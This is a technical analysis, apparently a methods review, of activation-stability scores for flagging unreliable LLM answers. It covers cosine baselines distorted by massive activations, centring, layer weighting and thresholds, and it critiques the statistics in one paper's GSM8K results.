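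Cutting the longer run to the length of the shorter one removes its end, which usually contains the answer to a math problem. Padding the shorter run with zeros lowers the similarity just because the lengths differ. For example, if one run has 100 tokens and the other repeats them exactly before adding 50 more, and all activation vectors have the same norm, the cosine is $\sqrt{100/150} \approx 0.82$.

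Two runs of equal length can still have misaligned positions. If one begins "The answer is" and the other "So the answer is", the second stays one word behind. Flattening then compares "answer" with "the" and "is" with "answer", and keeps comparing different words even if the rest of the two texts is identical.

Three common alternatives reduce each run to a vector of fixed size, whatever its length.

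| Method | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Flattening | Every position, in order | A fair comparison when length or wording differs |
| Mean pooling | The average content of the whole text | Word order and most of the effect of a local change |
| Last token | One state with access to the whole text | Details that no longer matter at the end |
| Answer token | The state where the answer appears | The working, except for its effect on that state |

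Mean pooling averages the activations over all positions. A change at one position out of 200 moves the average by only 1/200 of that change, so two runs with the same reasoning steps but different final numbers would have almost identical averages.

*Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) uses the last token to represent a whole prompt. In a generated answer, however, the last token is often a period or an end marker, and its activation mainly serves to predict what comes after the answer.

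To use the answer token, a researcher has to find the answer in the text, and an answer such as "1,250" may take up several tokens. When two runs give different answers, their activations at the answer also differ simply because the tokens differ, as with the coin flip. Comparing activations at the position just before the answer avoids this second problem.

### Why unrelated activations can look similar

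The cosine between two unrelated activations is often much higher than the near-zero value expected for random directions, because activations share a common average direction and a few coordinates are far larger than the rest.

A single large coordinate is enough. Suppose that two vectors both have the value 1,000 in one coordinate, and that each has 3,584 further coordinates drawn independently with mean 0 and variance 1. The shared coordinate contributes 1,000,000 to the dot product, while the others nearly cancel. Each squared length is about 1,003,584, so

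$$\cos(u,v) \approx \frac{1{,}000{,}000}{1{,}003{,}584} \approx 0.996,$$

although the vectors are unrelated in every other coordinate. Everything from no relation to perfect agreement in those coordinates falls between 0.996 and 1. The bfloat16 format would round any cosine in that range to either 0.9961 or 1.

Sahoo and colleagues report cosines of about 0.96 or more between individual passes. It is hard to tell whether this is close agreement without knowing the cosine for two unrelated problems.

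Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, measured how much each coordinate contributes to the cosine in four older language models. They averaged each coordinate's term, $u_i v_i / (\|u\|\|v\|)$, over 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. In layers 10 and 11 of XLNet, the average cosine between random tokens was 0.89 and 0.98, and one of the 768 coordinates accounted for at least 99% of each average. They call such coordinates rogue dimensions.

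When Timkey and van Schijndel set these dominant coordinates to zero in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, the predicted probabilities barely changed. Cosine similarity in those layers therefore mostly measured coordinates that hardly affected the predictions.

### Massive activations in open models

Newer models have even larger values. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) found them in a few fixed coordinates, such as 1415 and 2533 in LLaMA2-7B. An activation usually counts as massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least 1,000 times the median, so the example above is right at the threshold.

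Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, ran 24 open models from eight families on the same 5,000 texts. Twenty of the models passed the test. For six models, the table gives the largest activation value and the median size of the coordinates in the same token's activation. Most of the values come from one representative layer, so a model's overall maximum can be higher.

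| Model | Largest value | Median in the same token |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 956 | 3.42 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1,512 | 0.578 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13,248 | 5.00 |
| Qwen3-32B | 35,328 | 12.4 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 43,008 | 5.94 |
| Gemma-3-27B-it | 696,320 | 31.2 |

If the other coordinates are normally distributed and unrelated, the figures for Qwen2.5-7B imply a cosine of about 0.999 between two such activations. Qwen3.5-9B fails the test, but its figures would still imply a cosine near 0.9 with about 4,000 coordinates. Chen and colleagues did not measure the mathematics version of Qwen2.5-7B, though it has the same architecture.

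The maximum depends more on the model family than on size or age. It rose from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 and then fell sharply in Qwen3.5, and it was much higher in Gemma 3 than in Gemma 2. Two mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token, had maxima 14 and 23 times lower than ordinary models of similar total size. Because the maxima differ so much, a cosine threshold chosen for one model is unlikely to suit another.

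Massive activations usually occur at only a few token positions, most often the first. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that the first token's activation grows to hundreds of times its previous size at one early layer (layer 7 in Qwen3-4B and layer 4 in Qwen2.5-7B). In Qwen3-4B, it then points in nearly the same direction for common-sense questions, math problems and open-ended text.

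In a decoder-only model, the first position can attend only to itself, so its activation contains nothing about the rest of the question. Any two prompts that start with the same token have the same activation there, apart from noise or rounding. Flattening still gives this position a very large weight. Its dominance probably weakens toward the end of the network, since Sahoo and colleagues measured average activation lengths below 500 up to about layer 18 and around 1,200 at the peak.

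Mean pooling has the same problem. Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, pooled the activations of individual words and found cosine similarities of about 1.000 for essentially any pair, including random ones. He traced this to the first position and left that position out of his later measurements.

Activations at the last token can still share an average direction across prompts, even though using only that token leaves out the first position. A researcher can estimate this baseline $b$ by averaging the cosines between unrelated prompts at the same layer and position, then rescale each cosine between passes as $(\cos - b)/(1-b)$. A cosine of 0.96 becomes 0.95 with a baseline of 0.2, but only 0.80 with a baseline of 0.8.

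If a large coordinate had exactly the same value in every run, it would push all the cosines toward 1 but largely preserve their order. The AUROC depends only on that order, so a high baseline does not necessarily lower it. The ranking gets worse when the large coordinate varies between runs, because its changes then outweigh those in the other coordinates.

Timkey and van Schijndel tested this by removing the coordinates that contributed most to cosine similarity and checking how well the new cosines predicted the old ones. With one coordinate removed in layer 11 of BERT, the new cosines explained only 5% of the variance in the originals. In the last layer of GPT-2, they explained 82% with one coordinate removed and 23% with three removed. These results are for pairs of different tokens. Two runs on the same input may well vary less in these coordinates, but that would need to be checked.

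### Correcting for the baseline

Centring removes the average direction that the activations share. A researcher runs the model on a reference collection of texts, averages the activations at each layer to get $\mu$, and computes the cosine between $u - \mu$ and $v - \mu$. In the worked example, this removes the shared 1,000 and the cosine falls from 0.996 to about 0, as it should for unrelated vectors.

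Centring does not help if a coordinate is large and also varies a lot. Standardising deals with this by also dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation $\sigma_i$ over the reference texts:

$$z_i = \frac{u_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}.$$

Timkey and van Schijndel compared several corrections by how closely the resulting similarities matched human judgments of how related two words are. Standardising worked best and improved every model except in BERT's early layers. Centring alone helped in most cases, but not in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the large coordinates vary too much. Removing the main directions of variation generally helped, but how much depended on the number removed. Replacing each value with its rank within the vector also helped, usually less than standardising, but required no reference texts.

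These results are a good reason to try standardising first, but they do not show that it makes wrong answers easier to detect. A correction that brings out the meaning of words could still suppress whatever distinguishes a reliable answer.

Standardising activations before comparing them can change similarity rankings considerably. *Investigating Idiomaticity in Word Representations* (2024) compared the rankings from LLaMA2 activations before and after standardisation. The rank correlation was 0.96 for one set of English sentences but only 0.65 for another, which used more neutral contexts.

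Both corrections can also distort a comparison of two runs. After centring, an activation close to the average becomes a very short vector, so a small disturbance can turn it by a large angle. An input may look unstable only because its activation is near the average. Standardising magnifies coordinates that hardly vary across the reference texts, including any whose variation is mostly rounding noise.

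Leaving out the positions with massive activations is simpler and requires no averages. The first position is usually one of them, but there can be others. In LLaMA2-7B, for example, periods and line breaks can also carry massive activations, so a researcher should check the lengths of activations at every position before deciding which to leave out.

A similarity measure can probably leave out massive activations, even though the model depends on them. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which setting these values to zero severely damaged performance, but replacing them with their average over many inputs did little harm. This suggests that they carry little information about the particular input.

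### Alternatives to the cosine

Euclidean distance, $\|u-v\|$, is the length of the difference between two vectors. A coordinate with the same value in both cancels, so the distance in the worked example is about 85 with or without the shared 1,000. But a 1% change in a coordinate of 13,248 is a difference of 132, which is more than the distance produced by all the unrelated coordinates together. Timkey and van Schijndel found that a few coordinates also dominate distances. Distances grow with the length of the activations too, so researchers must rescale them before comparing a middle layer with a late one.

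Another option is to ignore the size of the activations and compare which MLP units are active in each run, for instance those with a value above zero. *Breaking the Loop* (2025), a study of inputs that trap a model in endless repetition, measures similarity as the share of identical entries in two activation states. It does this for every pair of tokens within one text, so the length of the text does not matter. The same procedure could compare two runs of different lengths, though researchers would still have to choose which pairs of tokens to count.

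The share of identical entries can have a high baseline too. If 5% of units are active in each run and the two sets are independent, about 90% of units still match, because most are inactive both times. Dividing the number of units active in both runs by the number active in either gives about 0.03 instead. Such measures give no extra weight to massive values. However, a negligible change can switch a unit near the threshold on or off, while a large change in a unit that stays active has no effect on the result.

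Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, is a standard way to compare the layers of different networks. It takes the activations for $m$ inputs from each network, arranges them as the rows of matrices $X$ and $Y$, and subtracts the average row from each. The linear version is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\|Y^{\top}X\|_F^2}{\|X^{\top}X\|_F\,\|Y^{\top}Y\|_F},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. CKA is high if inputs that are close together in one network are also close together in the other. It does not require coordinate 17 to mean the same thing in both, which is essential when comparing separately trained models. Two runs of one model already share their coordinates, so this flexibility only discards information.

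Klabunde and Lemmerich (2022), in *On the Prediction Instability of Graph Neural Networks*, used CKA for its normal purpose of comparing separately trained networks. They trained networks to classify the nodes of a graph, repeating the training 50 times from different random starting weights, and found that activations tended to be less stable in deeper layers. Their result concerns the stability of training over a whole dataset, so it cannot be used to identify which individual predictions to distrust.

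CKA is awkward for a single question because it needs a set of inputs. With one input, subtracting the average leaves only zeros, and the formula becomes 0/0. With two, the result is always 1 if each run gives them different activations. A researcher could treat the token positions of one text as the inputs instead, but this again requires the positions of the two runs to correspond. Also, if the activations at the first position are much larger than the others in both runs, they push CKA toward 1 regardless of the activations at other positions.

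Large coordinates can also distort CKA between models. Cárdenas Piepereit compared Qwen2-0.5B with FLAN-T5-base and got a CKA of 0.81 to 0.82 when both had random weights, but only 0.013 to 0.015 after training. He attributes this implausible result to a few very large coordinates. A measure that counts how many of an input's nearest neighbours are the same in both models was higher after training, as expected (0.18 to 0.30, compared with 0.05 to 0.06 for random weights).

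A researcher could also use nearest neighbours to compare two runs without fixing a cosine threshold, by checking whether the second run on a question is closer to the first run on that question than to runs on other questions. With tiny disturbances it almost always would be, so this check could separate questions only when the runs differ substantially, as they do with sampled tokens.

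## Combining the layers into one score

A model with 28 layers gives 28 layer similarities for each pair of runs, and an activation stability score has to reduce them to one number. Sahoo and colleagues do this with the mean and the variance. If $c_1, \dots, c_L$ are the similarities at the $L$ layers, then

$$m = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} c_\ell, \qquad v = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}(c_\ell - m)^2, \qquad S = m\,\big(1 - \min(v, 1)\big).$$

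Suppose a model has four layers, with similarities of 0.98, 0.96, 0.80 and 0.50. The mean is 0.81 and the variance is 0.0369, so $S = 0.81 \times 0.9631 = 0.780$.

The factor containing $v$ penalizes unevenness across layers. Sahoo and colleagues argue that a high variance indicates inconsistent computation, with activations that are stable in some layers and vary greatly in others. They cap the variance at 1 so that an extreme value cannot dominate the score, and they state that $S$ always lies between 0 and 1.

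### What the penalty does

The cap in $\min(v,1)$ never takes effect, because the variance $v$ of the similarities cannot exceed 1 even if they range from −1 to 1. If they range from 0 to 1 and have mean $m$, their variance is at most $m(1-m)$, which it reaches when each similarity is either 0 or 1. This limit is largest at $m = 0.5$, where it equals 0.25, so the penalty removes at most a quarter of the mean.

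The stated range is also wrong, since two runs with a similarity of −0.2 at every layer would have $S = -0.2$. This is unlikely with raw activations, which share a common average direction, but negative cosines are common after centring.

The penalty is weakest when scores are high. With a mean of 0.96, the variance is at most 0.0384, so $S$ is at least 0.923. Sahoo and colleagues report an average $S$ of 0.600, which implies an average $m$ between 0.60 and 0.80 if no similarity is negative. That is hard to reconcile with the cosines of about 0.96 they report for individual passes.

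A derivative shows how much each layer counts:

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial c_i} = \frac{1}{L}\Big[1 - v - 2m(c_i - m)\Big].$$

For similarities between 0 and 1, the bracket is always positive, because $v$ is at most 0.25 and $2m(c_i - m)$ is at most 0.5. More agreement at any layer therefore raises the score, as it should. The penalty also gives extra weight to the layers that agree least. In the four-layer example, the bracket is 0.69 for the first layer and 1.47 for the last, so a small change in the last layer's similarity moves $S$ about twice as much as the same change in the first.

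### Whether uneven layers should count against a prediction

Stability often differs between layers for reasons unrelated to the model's knowledge. When two runs produce mostly the same words, their early-layer activations can be similar simply because those layers encode the words. Late layers prepare the next token, so their activations may differ when the two runs are about to phrase the same answer differently.

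The experimenter can also make similarity uneven across layers by choosing where to add the disturbance. Liu and colleagues add noise from layer 20 of 32 onward, so it doesn't reach the first 19 layers, which agree exactly as long as the tokens match. If the other 13 layers have a similarity of 0.80, $S$ is 0.91. If the noise entered at the first layer and left all 32 layers at 0.80, $S$ would be 0.80.

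Some researchers treat the distribution of uncertainty across layers as useful in itself. *UAT-LITE* (2026) assigns each layer a percentage of the variance from repeated stochastic passes. In its example of an unanswerable reading-comprehension question, uncertainty grows steadily through the attention layers. The paper interprets such profiles as a clue to whether the uncertainty comes from an ambiguous input or from later reasoning. Its examples are only illustrations, but if the interpretation is right, a formula that lowers the score for every uneven profile discards this clue.

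Sahoo and colleagues' experiments do not show whether the penalty helps. Their ablation removes the whole stability score from their broader measure of faithfulness, so it does not compare $S$ with the plain mean $m$. That comparison would be easy to run on the same data.

### One layer, a band or the minimum

The variance does not depend on the order of the layers, so $S$ can be the same whether agreement between the runs keeps falling with depth or falls and later recovers. Agreement can recover if, for example, later layers add the same large vector to both runs. The three invented profiles below have the same $S$ to two decimal places, but other ways of combining the layers separate them.

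| Profile | Layer similarities | $m$ | $S$ | Mean of middle two | Minimum | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decline | 0.98, 0.96, 0.80, 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Dip and recovery | 0.98, 0.50, 0.80, 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.96 |
| Even | 0.78, 0.78, 0.78, 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.78 |

The declining profile looks most stable when scored on the middle two layers, the recovering profile when scored on the last layer, and the even profile when scored by the minimum. The minimum shows a disagreement at a single layer that an average would hide. But it depends on only one measurement, often an unusually noisy one, and it tends to be lower in models with more layers.

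### Which depths carry information about correctness

Probes, small classifiers that predict from one run's activations whether an answer is correct, are the best available guide to choosing layers. Like the results from Luan and colleagues' classifier, probe results are only indirect evidence about a score based on agreement between runs.

In *InternalInspector I²*, Beigi, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained such a classifier on different groups of layers in LLaMA-2-7B. Across three question-answering datasets, layers 13 to 17 generally worked better than layers 0 to 4 or 27 to 31, but using all the layers together worked best.

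Several later studies also find that early layers are weakest, but they disagree about the last ones. *SpanUQ* (2026), which estimates uncertainty for short spans of a longer answer, tested the layers of Qwen3-14B individually. The AUROC was 0.832 to 0.862 in layers 0 to 10, peaked at 0.893 to 0.897 in layers 20 to 26, and fell to 0.870 to 0.882 in layers 35 to 39. *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty* (2025) found that the signal was most reliable between half and three quarters of the way through several models and that precision dropped markedly in the final layers.

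Subramani, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *The ACUTE Protocol*, found no such drop. They trained a separate classifier on each layer of six models and tested the classifiers on MMLU. Performance was roughly flat over the first 40% of the layers, rose until about 65%, and then stayed flat.

*PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) reports that on HaluBench, a set of freely generated answers from several fields, AUROC for Llama-3.3-70B rises from 0.741 at 20% of the model's depth to 0.898 at 85%. A control that compares only the wording of answers, without access to the model, reached 0.77 on the same data. The layer at 20% depth was therefore no more informative than the text, and only the upper layers were clearly better.

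The choice of layer matters much less for some measures. *HIDE and Seek* (2025) detects hallucinations from the statistical dependence between a model's representations. It tested all 32 layers of Llama-3-8B and all 42 of Gemma-2-9B, and its scores barely changed from layer to layer. *DECK* (2026) trained probes on four layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, from a quarter of the way through to the last, and got AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.74 on TriviaQA. The layers differed more when *DECK* applied the probes to another dataset, SelfAware. Only the probe on the earliest layer was reliably better than chance, and the lower end of its confidence interval was just 0.51.

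Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection*, found that the best layer was always an intermediate one but varied considerably between models and datasets. They propose choosing it without labelled answers by using intrinsic dimension, which is roughly the smallest number of values needed to describe how activations vary across inputs. This dimension typically peaks once in the middle layers and again near the output. They hypothesize that the first peak reflects abstract meaning and the second reflects the return of surface wording. Their rule selects the first peak that isn't soon followed by a higher dimension. It found optimal or nearly optimal layers for their probes, but whether it would help in comparing two runs is unknown.

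Together, these results make a fair case for leaving out roughly the first 40% of the layers. They don't consistently support leaving out the last layers, though Wang and colleagues' hypothesis suggests doing so when the wording differs between runs.

### Equal and learned weights

Averaging many layers gives less independent information than the number of layers suggests. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) compared the weights that probes learned at different layers and found an average similarity of 0.81 between layers in the same phase of processing. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that the random errors in the similarities at any two layers have a correlation of $\rho$. Averaging $L$ layers is then worth only

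$$\frac{L}{1 + (L-1)\rho}$$

independent measurements. With 28 layers and a correlation of 0.8, this is 1.24.

Experiments with probes also show small gains from extra layers. In *SpanUQ*, averaging layers 22, 24 and 26 gave an AUROC of 0.904, compared with 0.897 for the best single layer, and using all seven layers from 20 to 26 did no better. Hussain and Kantarcioglu's combination of four layers beat the best single layer by 0.017 on HaluBench and 0.011 on TruthfulQA.

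Equal weights also make each phase count in proportion to its number of layers. If one phase covers 15 of a model's 28 layers, it makes up more than half of $m$, whether or not it is relevant to the answer. Sahoo and colleagues' results suggest that layers differ in importance. When they added noise to one layer at a time, accuracy fell most in the middle of the network, particularly at layer 6. This evidence is weak because the test used only 50 problems and noise in several other layers appeared to improve accuracy.

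Equal weights can still work well over a limited range of layers. In *Enhancing Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs with Expectation of Aggregated Internal Belief*, Xiao, Dou and colleagues (2025) ask a model to rate its answer from 0 to 9. They apply the unembedding to each of the last $k$ layers, average the results with equal weights, and take the expected rating as the confidence. For Llama3-8B on TriviaQA, the calibration error was 1.7 points, compared with 15.5 for the best competing method. The AUROC was only slightly better, at 0.615 versus 0.606.

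With labelled answers, a researcher can learn the weights:

$$S_\alpha = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \alpha_\ell\, c_\ell, \qquad \alpha = \mathrm{softmax}(\theta),$$

where training adjusts $\theta$. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) uses such weights to blend the activations themselves, in order to predict whether an answer came from the model's stored knowledge. Because the learned weights tended to spread over many layers in one type of probe, the paper replaces the softmax there with a function that can set weights to exactly zero.

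*Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models* (2025) is a closer precedent. It computes one uncertainty score per layer and trains a regression on them. Layer similarities could replace those scores. In a test with BERT, *Uncertainty Estimation of Transformers' Predictions via Topological Analysis of the Attention Matrices* (2023) found that selecting the most informative components gave better uncertainty estimates than averaging over all layers and attention heads.

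Learning a weight for each layer turns a score that needs no labels into a detector that must be trained on labelled data. When neighbouring layers are nearly interchangeable, the data may not determine how to divide the weight between them. Averaging within three or four bands of layers and learning one weight for each band would leave far fewer weights to estimate.

### More than two runs

With $K$ runs there are $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, and the natural extension is to average the layer similarity over all of them. Ten runs make 45 pairs, but there is no need to compute each cosine separately. Divide each run's activation by its length to get unit vectors $u_1, \dots, u_K$. Expanding the squared length of their sum gives

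$$\Big\|\sum_{i=1}^{K} u_i\Big\|^2 = K + 2\sum_{i<j} u_i \cdot u_j,$$

so the average similarity over all pairs is

$$\bar c = \frac{\big\|\sum_{i} u_i\big\|^2 - K}{K(K-1)}.$$

For three runs with pairwise cosines of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the squared length is $3 + 2 \times 2.4 = 7.8$, and the formula gives $(7.8-3)/6 = 0.8$. Software can store one running sum per layer instead of every run's activations.

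A single pair can be a very noisy estimate of this average when tokens are sampled. Suppose that 70% of a model's runs follow one line of reasoning and 30% another, with a cosine of 0.95 between runs of the same kind and 0.60 between runs of different kinds. The expected similarity is 0.80, but a single pair gives either 0.95 or 0.60. Both runs are of the same kind 58% of the time, and the question then looks as stable as one on which the model always follows the same line of reasoning. With ten runs, the chance that all are of the same kind is about 3%.

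The standard deviation of the estimate falls from 0.17 with two runs to 0.07 with five and 0.05 with ten. Ten runs give 45 pairs, but the pairs are not independent because each run appears in nine of them. If they were independent, the standard deviation would fall to 0.026.

A small disturbance of the activations usually needs fewer runs. If the difference between two runs is spread equally over $n$ independent directions, the dissimilarity $1-\cos$ from one pair has a relative standard deviation of about $\sqrt{2/n}$. This deviation is about 10% for 200 directions but 141% if a single direction dominates.

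When the score includes a variance penalty, it matters whether the pairs are averaged before or after computing $S$. Random error in a single pair makes the layers look more uneven than they are, which increases $v$. Averaging the pairs at each layer before computing $S$ reduces this error, while computing $S$ for each pair and then averaging the results leaves the penalty inflated.

Sahoo and colleagues compute stability from two passes but recommend at least three agreeing samples before deployment. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) uses ten sampled answers for a measure based on activations and five to measure agreement between answers. Generating these answers took most of the experiment's four to eight hours on a single consumer graphics card.

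### Setting a threshold

The right threshold for accepting an answer depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Subramani and colleagues give the rule for a calibrated probability $p$. Let $A$ be the benefit of accepting a correct answer instead of rejecting it, and $B$ the benefit of rejecting a wrong answer instead of accepting it. The best policy is to accept when

$$p > \frac{B}{A+B}.$$

If accepting a wrong answer is nine times as costly as rejecting a correct one, the threshold is 0.9.

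$S$ is not a probability, so a researcher first has to convert it to one using questions with known answers. Platt scaling fits a two-parameter logistic curve to the scores and outcomes. Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases, which assumes that higher stability never means lower accuracy. That assumption also needs to be checked against the data, because Grünefeld and colleagues found that the direction of a related measure could reverse between models.

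The labelled questions used to choose the threshold should be separate from those used to measure its error rate, because the chosen threshold will tend to suit the questions it was chosen on. Hussain and Kantarcioglu found that about 250 labelled examples brought their probes close to peak performance. A threshold has far fewer parameters than a probe, but estimating a low error rate still takes many answers. If 100 answers pass the threshold and ten are wrong, the estimated error rate of 10% has a standard error of three percentage points. Even with no errors among 60 accepted answers, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 5%.

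The questions must come from the same task. Suppose a threshold accepts 60% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones. If the model answers 80% of the questions correctly, about 8% of the accepted answers are wrong. On a harder set where it answers half correctly, 25% of the accepted answers are wrong, even though the score separates right from wrong answers just as well. The score may also separate them less well on a different task. Beigi and colleagues' trained classifier judged 81.5% of MMLU answers correctly after training on MMLU, but only 59.8% after training on other kinds of tasks.

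The model must also be the same, because the baseline cosine depends on its largest activations. The number format may need to match too. *DECK* compared Llama-3-8B-Instruct in a 16-bit format with a version compressed to 4 bits and found an average cosine of 0.98 between their last-layer activations on identical text. Two ordinary runs of one version could easily differ less than these two versions did.

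Finally, the source of variation and its size must stay fixed. For small noise, the dissimilarity grows with the square of the noise level, so doubling the noise lowers a similarity of 0.98 to about 0.92. A system with a threshold of 0.95 would accept the answer at the lower noise level and reject it at the higher one.

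## What the score predicted on grade-school mathematics problems

Sahoo and colleagues applied their stability score $S$ to the answers of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 500 problems from GSM8K, of which the model solved 305 (61%). They counted an answer as stable if $S$ was at least 0.65. They called stable answers "true positives" when correct and "silent failures" when wrong, and unstable answers "lucky guesses" when correct and "true negatives" when wrong.

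| | Correct | Wrong | Total | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable ($S \ge 0.65$) | 56 | 44 | 100 | 56% |
| Unstable ($S < 0.65$) | 249 | 151 | 400 | 62% |
| All | 305 | 195 | 500 | 61% |

The accuracies for stable and unstable answers are not in the paper but can be calculated from its counts. Stable answers were correct slightly less often than unstable ones, so stability did not identify correct answers at this threshold. A two-proportion z-test gives $z \approx -1.15$ and $p \approx 0.25$, meaning that a gap at least this large would arise about one time in four even if stability were unrelated to correctness.

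A selective-prediction system that gave only the stable answers would answer 20% of the problems and get 44% of those wrong, compared with 39% if it answered everything. Sahoo and colleagues nevertheless recommend sending answers with $S$ below 0.65 to a human reviewer. On these problems, the reviewer would receive 400 answers, 249 of them already correct, and 44 of the 100 unreviewed answers would be wrong.

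The sample has only 100 stable answers, so it cannot rule out a small benefit. The 95% confidence interval runs from stable answers being 17 points less accurate to their being about 5 points more accurate. A different threshold might also do better. The paper's table of correlations with correctness has no row for $S$ alone, so the four counts are the paper's most direct evidence on the stability hypothesis.

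### The claim that 81.6% of correct answers were unreliable

The paper's abstract states that 81.6% of the model's correct predictions "emerge through computationally inconsistent pathways". This is the share of correct answers with $S$ below 0.65 (249 of 305). The figure is less alarming than it sounds, because 80% of all answers fell below that threshold, including 77% of the wrong ones.

If 400 of the 500 answers had been labelled unstable at random, on average 80% of the correct answers would have come from "inconsistent pathways", and 7.8% of all answers would have been "silent failures". The reported figures are 81.6% and 8.8%. The percentages also depend on the threshold. Lowering it would reclassify some lucky guesses as true positives without any change in the model.

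The 81.6% is evidence of unreliability only if a low $S$ indicates unreliable reasoning, and the counts don't support that. A correct answer is lucky in the ordinary sense if the model would often fail on a second attempt or a reworded version of the problem. Sahoo and colleagues predict that models with many lucky guesses will fail on reformulated problems, but they did not test this.

Another way to find out is to check the written solution. *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (Shukla, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that reaches the right answer because its two arithmetic errors cancel out. The paper confusingly uses "silent failure" to mean a right answer with invalid reasoning. Shukla and colleagues plan to have experts judge whether each derivation is valid, separately from whether its answer is correct.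 Such judgments could show whether the 249 lucky guesses contain more invalid derivations than the 56 true positives.

### How much of "fidelity" is the number of steps

Stability was one part of the paper's composite measure of faithful reasoning, which Sahoo and colleagues also call fidelity:

$$\mathcal F = 0.35\,S + 0.35\,A + 0.30\,E.$$

The alignment score $A$ compares a problem's steps with the model's "reasoning transitions", the layers where the change in the activations' average length is in the top quarter of all such changes. A model with 28 layers has 27 changes between neighbouring layers, so seven of them are in the top quarter for every problem. The paper reports 7.00 transitions for both models and both prompting styles it tested, and presents this as a similarity in how the models reason, but the definition guarantees that count.

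With the number of transitions fixed at seven, alignment depends only on the expected number of steps $s$, which comes with the problem and not from the model:

$$A = \frac{1}{1 + \left|\log\dfrac{7/28 + 0.01}{s/28 + 0.01}\right|}.$$

The efficiency score $E$ is almost as limited. It is $1/(1+|D - s/28|)$, where $D$ measures how much of its depth the model uses. Forty percent of $D$ comes from the share of layers whose activations are longer than the median, which is always half, and another 30% comes from the seven transitions. Only the last 30% can vary, and more than 90% of the values of $D$ lie within a range of 0.01. With the average $D$ of 0.514, the formulas give these values:

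| Steps in the problem | Alignment $A$ | Efficiency $E$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| 6 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| 7 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| 8 | 0.89 | 0.81 |

Both scores rise with the number of steps, at least up to seven. Longer problems are also harder, and the paper reports a correlation of −0.27 between the number of steps and correctness. Nearly two thirds of the weight in fidelity therefore goes to scores that tend to be higher on problems the model gets wrong. This alone would produce a negative correlation between fidelity and correctness, even if faithful reasoning did not hurt performance. Fidelity is also hard to use on a new question, because someone must first supply the expected number of steps.

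### Did fidelity predict correct answers?

The paper's results on grade-school mathematics problems contradict each other. Its correlation table gives $r = -0.21$ between fidelity and correctness, so higher fidelity goes with more errors. But according to the text, fidelity "robustly predicts correctness", with an AUROC of 0.78 and an average fidelity of 0.79 for correct answers and 0.56 for wrong ones.

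When a variable has only two values, such as correct and wrong, its correlation with another variable has the same sign as the difference between the two groups' averages. If correct answers had the higher average, $r$ had to be positive. With the standard deviations given for the two groups (0.09 and 0.14), it would be about +0.71.

The AUROC conflicts with the table as well. The table also lists a Spearman correlation, which uses only the ranking of the scores, and AUROC depends on the same ranking. If few scores are tied and a share $q$ of the answers is correct, the two are linked by

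$$\rho \approx \sqrt{12\,q(1-q)}\;\big(\mathrm{AUROC} - 0.5\big).$$

With $q = 0.61$, the reported Spearman correlation of −0.205 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.38. An AUROC of 0.78 would need a correlation of about +0.47. Ties could move the 0.38 somewhat closer to 0.5, but not above it.

Sahoo and colleagues attribute the contradiction to a "binary classification threshold artifact". They say that the continuous fidelity score predicts correctness, but that dividing answers into faithful and unfaithful reverses the relationship. This cannot be right, because the −0.21 is a correlation with the continuous score, and the calculation described in their appendix uses no threshold on fidelity.

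Most of the other figures are more consistent with the negative correlation. Two groups with averages of 0.79 and 0.56 would give fidelity an overall standard deviation of at least 0.11, even if every answer within a group had the same score, but the reported value is 0.09. The paper also reports that correct answers are concentrated between 0.6 and 0.75, which doesn't fit an average of 0.79. A correlation of −0.21 implies averages of roughly 0.66 for correct answers and 0.70 for wrong ones.

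Fidelity's correlation of −0.21 with correctness can be approximately reconstructed from its components. If alignment and efficiency correlate with correctness as strongly as the number of steps does (−0.27), and stability as weakly as the table of outcomes suggests (−0.05), then the reported spread of each component gives a correlation of about −0.21 for fidelity.

In one result, however, higher fidelity did go with higher accuracy. On problems of medium difficulty, the model was right 73% of the time when fidelity was high and 46% when it was low. But accuracy on medium problems was about 70% overall, so only about one in nine of them can have been in the low-fidelity group. Without the counts or the figures for easy and hard problems, this comparison is weak evidence.

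The table gives a p-value of 0.002 for the negative correlation ($r$ = −0.21), but for 500 problems it should be a few in a million. A value of 0.002 would fit a sample of about 220, although the p-values for depth and entropy in the same table do fit 500. The appendix also gives the correlation for fidelity as −0.27, which may be a mix-up with the figure for the number of steps.

### Removing stability from the measure

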